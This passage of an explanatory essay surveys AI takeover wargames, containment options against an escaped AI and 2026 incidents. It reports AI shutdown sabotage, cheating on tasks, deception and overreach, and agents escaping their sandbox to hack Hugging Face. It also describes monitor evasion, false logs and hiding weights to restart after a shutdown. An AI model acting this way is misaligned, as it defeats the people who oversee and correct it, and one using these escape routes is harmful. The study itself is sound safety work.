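2. Almost all the chips go into licensed data centres, which both countries can inspect. AI companies publish their research methods, so outsiders can see how they train their models.
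3. The two countries raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts. They pause there and use the AIs to work on alignment.
4. Superintelligence comes only after this work has succeeded. If it hasn't succeeded by 2040, the pause continues.

The remaining 1.5% of chips could supply covert projects like those in the unfinished games. The writers calculate that a country using all its hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever better AIs. The official projects have to finish before then.

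The plan also has to allow for the deal breaking down. Chip production keeps growing during the pause, so if the deal broke down in 2035, the new race would be much faster than the one before the deal. Under the plan, each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Kokotajlo suggests putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or starting a world war.

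During the long pause, people rely on confining the AIs because they can't yet be sure the AIs are aligned. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. If an AI escapes or nearly escapes, people prepare to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

Companies in the scenario still sell AI services from monitored data centres, but the centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. At 100 kilobits a second, a 10-terabyte model would take about 25 years to copy, but a link of that speed carries only enough uncompressed text for about 500 people reading at a normal pace. Unless models are far larger by then, centres with many customers will need faster links, which will make them easier for a model to escape from.

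*Plan A* assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests. About ten of the AI Futures Project's games make a similar assumption, starting after the United States and China have informally agreed to something like the plan. Humans do much better on average in these games, but one of the hardest steps has been completed before play begins. *Plan A* puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

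Some of the games that started with an agreement also went badly. In one, the two countries limited compute for AI development but didn't require companies to reveal what they were doing with it. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with advanced AIs and alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limit, and misaligned AIs took over. Something like this happened about twice. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

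Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a broken promise but can't give a country a reason to keep its promise once its leaders or its relative power have changed. The game with the new administration failed in much this way. The right to destroy each other's new data centres partly addresses this problem, since a country that left the deal would lose some of what it had gained. It would help much less if both countries wanted to leave at the same time.

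Kokotajlo would now start the story with the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same. That order would give China more reason to take the offer seriously, and some of the benefits of regulation would come at once, even if the talks failed.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is older than the AI Futures Project's game and has stricter rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Usually, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. The designers have made five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play game and an educational board game, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game.

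In each round:

- A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its researchers' effort among AI projects.
- The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret.
- The facilitator works out the results. These depend partly on each team's budget and its scores for soft power, military power and cyber power, and partly on dice.
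- New AI systems can cause harm, such as misinformation, which players may try to reduce.

The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, another dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. Several teams often build it on the last turn, each rolling separately, and one unsafe AI is enough for a bad ending. If each AI had a 70% chance of being safe, two AIs would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time.

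The same things tend to happen before the roll. Players very often steal model weights or research secrets, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, and cyber power frequently decides who is ahead at the end. Companies tell governments that safety is important but often neglect it themselves until the last moment. The side losing the race sometimes attacks to stop the leader, and in a few games somebody uses nuclear weapons. Good endings almost always require rivals to coordinate, but players agree to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and then at least one party usually cheats.

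These results provide very little evidence about whether people could catch or contain a misaligned AI. No team plays the AI, and it often arrives on the final turn. The roll gives one result for everything that might follow, including whether anyone notices the problem and how the AI responds, so an "unsafe" roll could mean an immediate takeover or a long struggle that people eventually lose. The 43 games therefore can't show how often containment would succeed. They give evidence about the conditions in which people would have to attempt it, which are usually poor, with stolen weights, secret projects and little trust.

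### Who decides what works?

Some of the findings follow from the rules. Governments in Intelligence Rising keep reacting too late to what the companies have done, but the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The players knew this could happen but seldom prevented it, and the designers didn't build that result into the game.

Facilitators have a lot of influence even in a game with detailed rules. They judge whether Congress would let the President nationalise a company, for example, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that facilitators differed slightly in how they determined an advanced AI's safety. Three people facilitated all 43 games. They had also helped design the game, and they wrote the analysis with a colleague who hadn't run any games. They had filled in a report form for only 17 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.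 Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

The AI Futures Project's game leaves even more to the facilitator. One participant wanted the game to respond faithfully to players' creative strategies, but felt limited by how quickly the facilitator had to make decisions. A facilitator with two minutes to rule on a cyberattack will probably rely on what they already believed about cyberattacks.

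Persuasion is especially difficult to simulate. The person playing the AI can't be superhumanly persuasive, so the game needs an assumption about how much the AI could persuade people to do. If the AI can win over a president in one conversation, the country's cyber defences hardly matter. The player who described the two games wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. Running the same game several times with weaker persuasion would help show how much the results depend on this assumption.

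Another reader of that account objected that the game had too few AI factions. Copies of one model can have different goals if people give them different instructions, so the real world might contain thousands or millions of factions. Someone familiar with the game replied that it did include many, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the compute and money. The small ones could cause trouble and raise warnings but had little power. That answer is reasonable if compute stays as concentrated as it was in the game, but less so if good models run cheaply everywhere.

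### Who is in the room?

Participants in Intelligence Rising usually know more about AI than the average person. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many members of that movement worry about catastrophic AI risk. Such players understand the technology but may overestimate how quickly a real minister would accept that an AI was dangerous. They also struggle with unfamiliar roles. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI*, that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States.

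Who is invited also determines which problems people look for. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a game about advanced AI and animal welfare. According to *AGI animals wargame*, great-power conflict and food shortages repeatedly overrode their efforts, and mass campaigns struggled because governments feared unrest. A group of security officials might never have noticed these obstacles, since none of them would have been trying to help animals, though they would probably have noticed other problems that the animal advocates missed.

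### Six likely steps make an unlikely story

A written scenario avoids the problems with dice and facilitators, but it depends on a long series of events. For example, in a story where people contain an escaped AI, someone notices the escape, investigators establish that an AI is responsible, governments agree on a response, cloud companies carry it out, no country shelters the AI, and the search continues until the danger has passed. Each step might seem about 80% likely.

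If the six steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. The same calculation works for connected steps if each 80% is the chance of a step once all the earlier ones have happened. But people often estimate each step separately. If every step depends heavily on the government's competence, the chance of the whole story could then be as high as 80%.

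A seventh step at 80% would reduce the 26% to 21%, even though the extra detail would make the story easier to picture and perhaps more convincing. As with AI 2027's slowdown ending, the figure applies to only one route. Governments might instead shut down the right data centres without ever working out who was attacking them.

### How much can a count of games rule out?

Counting the endings of many games avoids multiplying guesses together, but counts from a small number of games can vary a lot by chance. If an outcome never appears in *n* games, the usual 95% upper bound on its probability is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. An outcome with that probability would have a 5% chance of never appearing.

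| Exercise | Approximate number of runs | Highest plausible frequency of an outcome that never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 53% |
| AI Futures games that start with Plan A | 10 | 26% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 7% |
| All AI Futures games | 100 | 3% |

Even if no group in Robot Insurgency had suggested a particular response, similar groups might still suggest it more than half the time. Estimates are also imprecise for outcomes that do appear. If four games in 100 ended with a hunted rogue AI and a worldwide shutdown, the 95% range for how often that ending occurs is about 1–10%. For two takeovers in ten Plan A games, the range is about 3–56%. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A is within that range, but so are 5% and 50%.

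These figures assume that the runs are independent random samples. The runs aren't, because the same few people design and run the games and exchange ideas between sessions. If each of Intelligence Rising's three facilitators always produced the same ending in their own games, the 43 games would contain no more information than three, and the bound would rise from 7% to 63%. That is an extreme case, but the true number of independent runs must be well below 43.

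Running more games would reduce the effect of chance on the results, but it would not correct for assumptions that every game shares. Running the AI Futures Project's exercise 10,000 times would show very accurately how often AIs take over under its rules. To learn about the real world, people would also need to know how closely those rules resemble it, which they can't learn by running more games.

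### Finding moves without estimating probabilities

People who run these games can reply that they aren't trying to estimate probabilities. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." He expects that any success will come from improvising, but that people will improvise better if they have already thought through many possibilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a recognised type of policy game called the innovation game. Its purpose is to find options that people have overlooked, so it needs to produce a good idea only once.

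The AI Futures Project's games have produced several findings. The failed agreement showed that limiting compute without transparency can also deprive researchers of the compute they need to make AI safe. The game with the power-seeking AI highlighted that companies have no good tests for whether a model seeks power or manipulates people, and that such tests are hard to build. In the same game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan even more important because one month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining compute. The player who reported this pointed out that a new AI design requiring a different kind of chip could have the same effect without a missile strike.

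None of these ideas depends on how often the game turns out a particular way. A company can start building tests for manipulation after seeing one game in which it needed them. But to decide whether those tests are worth more than its other safety work, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely the problem is.

Ideas from a game also need checking outside it, because a facilitator may have allowed a move that would fail in reality or ruled out one that would work. Experts can test some claims directly, for instance by measuring how quickly data could leave a secure building.

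The games are much weaker evidence when nobody finds a move, because the players may have missed one. No player in the AI Futures Project's early games had Agent-4 plant a backdoor before its shutdown, but a reader of AI 2027 thought of it.

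## Plans for containing an AI that is out of control

In the AI Futures Project's games, governments sometimes respond to an escaped AI by shutting down most of the world's data centres, and the facilitator decides how well that works. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted shutdown tools but doubted that the country had them. A few researchers have tried to work out what such tools could be, how far each would reach and how many people each would hurt.

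### Three options against an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and officials have established that it threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the Robot Insurgency report, looked for responses that the United States could carry out alone, quickly and with global effect. These criteria exclude local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any attempt to bargain with the AI.

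The first option is to attack the rogue AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into the computers the rogue AI was running on and delete it. In principle, both could follow the rogue AI anywhere. They would do less damage than the other two options, although vermin would also slow down any hospital or bank whose computers they occupied.

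A hunter/killer has to be an excellent hacker and adapt quickly, much like the AI it is hunting. If its developers restrict it heavily, it may lose, but otherwise it may become a second rogue AI. Its owners could give it whole data centres, a big advantage over a rogue AI that has to find chips wherever it can. Vermin have a similar control problem, because a built-in off switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, but they are still highly speculative.

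The second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't copy itself to new places or coordinate the copies it has. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- Stop the routing. Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
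- Switch off the directory. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington might be able to get all of them to act. Other computers keep copies of the records, however, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and never need the names.
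- Disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by satellite and private cable.

A partial shutdown that slows connections could still be useful, because copying a large model takes far more data than sending messages. A 10-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy at 10 gigabits a second and about nine days at 100 megabits a second. A 50-gigabyte model would take about an hour at the slower speed, so a partial shutdown would do much more to stop a frontier model than a small one.

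Shutting down the internet would severely harm people, since payments, traffic control, emergency services and the systems that run factories and power stations all use it. It would also leave existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to find them without the internet to coordinate the search.

The third option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which causes a voltage surge in electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse can put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and many large data centres may have similar protection. Long power lines pick up much more of the energy, so the pulse might damage the electricity grid more reliably than the AI's chips.

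One explosion creates a field of at least three quarters of the maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spread out over time, because the atmosphere takes time to recover between pulses. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first few for the start of a nuclear war.

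Vermeer concludes that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) may not be viable. If officials know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there instead. Otherwise, they have to destroy electronics across whole continents and hope that the AI depends on them more than people do.

A government could also combine the options, starting with hunter/killer AIs, then restricting the internet, and keeping HEMP as a last resort. The hunter/killer AIs would go first because they need the network to reach their target. Vermeer doubts that even all three together would be enough, and sees more hope in preventing such a crisis or agreeing beforehand with other countries on a coordinated response. These doubts are about a country acting alone against an AI that is already everywhere, and apply much less to an AI in a few known buildings.

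### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher, one of the reviewers of Vermeer's paper, published a broader framework in May 2026 that also covers smaller incidents. Its response measures are for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. The framework divides these cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones. In an accidental case, thousands of AI agents might compete for electricity or money and use up the supply before anyone can intervene, even though none of them is trying to escape.

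Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading goes outside safe limits. Adversarial cases call for escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

Mistaking an adversarial AI for an accident could be dangerous, because people may reset the circuit breaker after an hour and let the AI out again. The players in Robot Insurgency spent a whole turn unable to tell what was attacking them, and Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of the framework. The framework's accidental cases also include societies that slowly become so dependent on AI that they can't switch it off. A circuit breaker wouldn't help with that, because the change is too gradual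 to trip it.

To contain an AI, people have to cut off the infrastructure it depends on. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds, roughly in order of how much harm a shutdown would do: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and the power supply. An AI needs all five to operate worldwide, but one or two may be enough to survive locally. For example, a copy on a server with its own solar panels doesn't need a factory until a part has to be replaced.

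The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures affect no more than about one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, mainly data centres, networks and robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and factories, over a wide area.

### An AI in 40 data centres

Suppose a rogue AI is running in 40 data centres in five countries and has begun attacking ports and water systems. It deliberately hides from people by posing as an ordinary cloud customer, so the case is adversarial. Most of its hardware is in buildings the authorities can reach, so regaining control looks costly but possible.

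| Class | What people could do | Who has to act | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disable the copies on the developer's own servers, monitor for others, and isolate one data centre | The developer and one data-centre operator | That data centre's customers lose their service |
| 1 | Shut down all the affected data centres, cut the network links between them, and disable robots the AI could use | Five governments and many cloud and network companies | Banks, shops and hospitals lose computing, and supply chains may fail within days |
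| 2 | Shut down power and factories across large regions | Heads of government | Medical equipment, water and food supplies fail, possibly for billions of people |

Class 0 measures would have been enough while the AI was in one data centre, but they do little once it has spread to 39 others. Gruetzemacher expects few cases between these extremes, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many.

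Class 1 measures depend on finding the AI. If investigators have a 90% chance of identifying it in each of the 40 data centres, they will miss four on average, and the chance that they miss none is under 2%. Even with a 99% chance for each, they would find all 40 only about two thirds of the time. Missing four may be acceptable for containment, since that could be too few for the AI to do much damage, but removing the AI requires finding it in all 40. If one of the five governments refuses to cooperate, the AI may keep all the data centres in that country.

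That leaves Class 2, for which Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. It would make sense only if the alternative were something like humanity losing control for good.

A highly capable AI is easiest to stop just after it escapes, when it still relies on hardware that people can identify and hasn't yet built up spare copies. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". In the example, an operator could have ended the crisis then by isolating one data centre. But the evidence was also weakest then, because nobody had yet seen an attack on a port.

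### Removing the AI before the power comes back

Once the AI is contained, people have to neutralise it before they lift the restrictions. In the example, four surviving data centres could send new copies of the AI to the other 36 as soon as they reconnect. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AIs mainly at this stage, because they don't cut off the rogue AI's infrastructure quickly enough to contain it.

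An AI that expected a shutdown could make itself much harder to neutralise. Gruetzemacher describes one that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on thousands of phones and home computers. It leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When people seem to be lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the weights and starts the AI with instructions written before the shutdown. The new copy would probably run very slowly across so many devices, but it would know why the previous attempt failed.

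Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a limited "safe mode" while people check them. People could also keep some restrictions indefinitely, such as restoring power but not the old network, and then replace the hardware altogether. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, governments similarly switch off about 90% of AI compute and wait for new chips. Gruetzemacher thinks real governments would be unlikely to go this far unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. If the rogue AI stayed quiet for a few months, people would be strongly tempted to plug everything back in.

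### Cutting the power to one building

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper from October, found that American officials could not count on being able to switch off even a single data centre, a task that sounds easy compared with Class 2. If the country decided that an AI had escaped, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power quickly.

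The paper sets out six steps, from the most precise to the crudest:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, notices the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the AI and cancels its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the building.
5. The government makes network companies disconnect the building.
6. A utility or the government cuts the electricity.

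Colgan and colleagues illustrate how containment plans can fail with a scenario in which a mid-sized company uses an AI agent for commercial hacking work. The company licensed the underlying model, so the developer can't switch off the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new accounts that nobody has listed. It also sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

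Somebody then has to persuade or force the data-centre operator to act, which may take a court order. Cutting the electricity is a weak alternative because data centres have backup power, which kept some running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so officials might have to search many small sites as well as the few enormous ones they know about.

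The white paper assumes that the agent can't quickly move elsewhere. In Air and colleagues' tests, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to a poorly defended machine. If a real agent could find suitable machines that easily, even a court order issued the same day would be too slow.

A developer might also have trouble at the third step, on its own servers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour in the models tested but didn't eliminate it in all of them. However, the script was inside the environment where the model was working. A switch that the model can't reach should be much harder to sabotage, provided that the model can't persuade someone not to use it.

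### When is it an emergency?

Under all these plans, someone must decide that an emergency has begun. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to a loss of control, borrowing ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, still found no clear threshold for an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate.

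Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends mainly on the developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and that few outsiders check the results. Anyone can run a public model without being monitored. The report recommends that governments agree on what counts as loss of control, consider making companies report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and track large amounts of compute. Developers should write down who raises the alarm and who responds, then practise the procedure. These measures require no new inventions, so they are a more realistic first step than digital vermin.

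The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels could supply a threshold. Ritika Verma explains in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that a situation moves from Level 3 to Level 4 when people can no longer reverse it. At Level 4, they can restore a safe state only with destructive measures. In Gruetzemacher's terms, a government that waits for Level 4 has probably lost the chance to solve the problem with Class 0 measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 the AI may be in use on a large scale and acting faster than people can respond. The best time to intervene is therefore at Level 3 or earlier, although officials will find intervention harder to justify then.

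### Who gives the order?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then issue an emergency order to the company. The company would carry it out, and officials could inspect the results. An order could first disable one of the model's abilities or give it less compute, before moving to a full shutdown.

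The secretary could act if an AI sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring systems or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage would also qualify. The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency would be well above that threshold for deaths, but officials would first have to establish that an AI had caused them.

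The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in compute to develop, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. So it probably wouldn't cover the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example. The mid-sized company using the agent is too small, and the developer, which may be large enough, doesn't control it. The bill is better suited to an AI that is still on a big company's servers, where a shutdown is also easiest.

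Other proposals would leave companies in control of shutdowns. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, that would require developers to maintain and operate their own emergency shutdown mechanisms. This avoids giving the government a powerful new tool, but a company would have to decide to shut down its own main product, perhaps while a competitor's kept running.

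A government could also misuse the power. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many American governors can already suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property in an emergency, under laws written for floods and fires. It argues for objective triggers for such powers, so a company's internal warning wouldn't be enough to invoke them without independent scrutiny. That is a sensible protection against false alarms and power grabs, but in AI 2027 an internal memo is the only warning while Agent-4 is still easy to stop, so the independent reviewers would need to be ready to start the same day.

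### Has anyone adopted a plan?

No government or leading AI company appears to have publicly adopted a full response plan like Gruetzemacher's, though parts of such a plan exist or are under discussion.

In the United States, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, and a House version followed eight days later. California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards in November. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that none of the emergency-shutdown proposals in California or Congress had become law as of 23 November. An executive order from June lets the federal government assess the most advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*, but this is a preventive measure,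 not a plan for handling a crisis. Stix and colleagues mention California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks to address loss of control.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published safety frameworks. Google DeepMind updated its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to shut them down. Gruetzemacher still thinks developers need separate plans for an AI that is already out of control, including rules for reporting worrying behaviour and automatic ways to stop it. Without much more regulation, developers are probably the only ones who could keep an adversarial incident within Class 0.

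The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a channel to Beijing, and at a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump also said that America would not be "putting on brakes". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Until they do, either government might not know about an incident that it should report to the other.

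### Would leaders go through with it?

A Class 2 shutdown could kill many of the people it is meant to protect. Suppose it would kill 2 million people and has a 50% chance of stopping the AI, which would otherwise kill 100 million if it attacked. If *p* is the chance that it will attack, the shutdown saves lives on average when

*p* × 0.5 × 100 million > 2 million,

which means when *p* is above 4%.

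If these numbers were right and nothing else mattered, a leader who thought the chance of an attack was 10% should therefore order the shutdown. But the shutdown would certainly kill 2 million people, the leader would be responsible for their deaths, and there would be a 90% chance that no attack was coming. Many leaders would refuse, or wait for evidence that arrived too late.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. Taken literally, this would mean waiting for 2 million deaths in the example, even if everyone could see that 100 million more were likely. The description of Class 2 uses a better test, which compares the harm the shutdown would do with the threat that remains.

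Leaders would find the decision easier if the shutdown did less harm. With emergency food, medicine and backup power, it might kill 200,000 people instead of 2 million, and the threshold would fall from 4% to 0.4%. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment and recommends starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The same preparations would help in a war or natural disaster, so a government could justify them without convincing voters that AI is dangerous. Gruetzemacher therefore considers resilience much easier politically than slowing down AI, but notes that no country has acted on the food research.

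A capable AI might act before leaders decide whether to shut it down. Colgan and colleagues point out that it could persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or hack the systems that would carry it out. The AI might therefore make several safeguards fail together. For example, one convincing set of false logs might stop people from taking any of the six available steps, which makes having six less reassuring.

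Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience is meant to prevent such attacks with barriers that even a superintelligent AI can't get around. Power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker can override, and restarting a station could require two people on site. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a code from equipment under human control. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that if defences could stop a superintelligence from doing harm, they would also protect against a company or rogue state trying to take over with an obedient one.

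These safeguards also create problems. Robots that need regular codes might stop if people cut the network that delivers the codes, which would help against a hostile robot factory but could also disable a robotic ambulance. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if anyone compromises them, so a hacker who couldn't take over a power grid might still be able to black it out. Many of the safeguards would also have to exist worldwide, because an AI could build its factories in a country without them.

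Gruetzemacher argues that both kinds of resilience could deter an AI from trying to take over. If a country can survive without its data centres for a month, its threat to switch them off is more believable. An AI planning a takeover would then have to prepare for a shutdown it might otherwise have expected leaders to refuse. This could deter an AI that has something to lose, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that one about to be replaced might take large risks anyway. In the AI Futures Project's variant, Agent-4 and Deep-2 provoke a crisis because Elara-3 is about to overtake them. Threats alone would probably do little to deter such an AI, but it might hold back if people also offered it a deal.

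Deterrence requires the AI to know that people can shut it down, but secrecy makes the shutdown harder to sabotage. Governments could publicise their food reserves and physical off switches, which are still useful if the AI knows about them. They would have more reason to hide the location of their monitoring equipment and the passwords for their emergency communications.

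## Detection and response in the real incidents of 2026

Containment plans begin after somebody has noticed that an AI is out of control, and Gruetzemacher's framework deliberately leaves out detection. Real AI agents misbehaved often enough in 2026 to provide some evidence about how it happens. None of these incidents was a takeover attempt, and the agents were mostly trying to finish a task or pass a test. But staff and officials had to notice the problem, decide what to do and warn others. They would have much the same jobs in a takeover attempt, so the incidents give some idea of how quickly they would act.

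### What METR found inside four AI companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether a model could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that models in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

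The motive is fairly mundane, since extra computing power helps agents finish hard tasks or look as if they have. Agents routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people for the same purpose. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

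The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. METR researcher David Rein collected 16 good and 16 bad plans for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in any of four runs. A rogue AI that earned so little couldn't pay for its own chips, let alone those needed by the growing population of AIs in METR's earlier threat model.

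Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't read Rein's notes, whereas a real model at that time, unlike Agent-4 in AI 2027, had to do its difficult reasoning in readable text. METR thinks monitors with access to the notes would have caught Rein almost immediately. Rein estimated that Anthropic could easily miss any one rogue action but would catch a misaligned model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything.

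METR also collected 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classifies 25 of them as both overreach and deception, and five included steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of what it had done, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, 18 of the cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and only two from companies' confidential reports. METR couldn't rule out much worse cases that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

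### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face hack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, which had been seeing signs of trouble since May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give this chronology:

- Late May: agents in training had found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this.
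- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- 5 July: a shared service had crashed under the agents' activity the night before, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests two days later.
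- 8–13 July: agents rebuilt their message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- 19–21 July: a new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to Hugging Face on the second day and told the public on the third.

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before they attacked anyone on this scale. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May. The people who could stop the tests were missing information that another team at OpenAI had, whereas in RAND's exercises officials lack information that the AI companies have.

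In a talk reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton said that staff didn't realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. His account gives Hugging Face more credit for the discovery than OpenAI's chronology does. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed well after the threat had been contained, when the FBI already knew about it.

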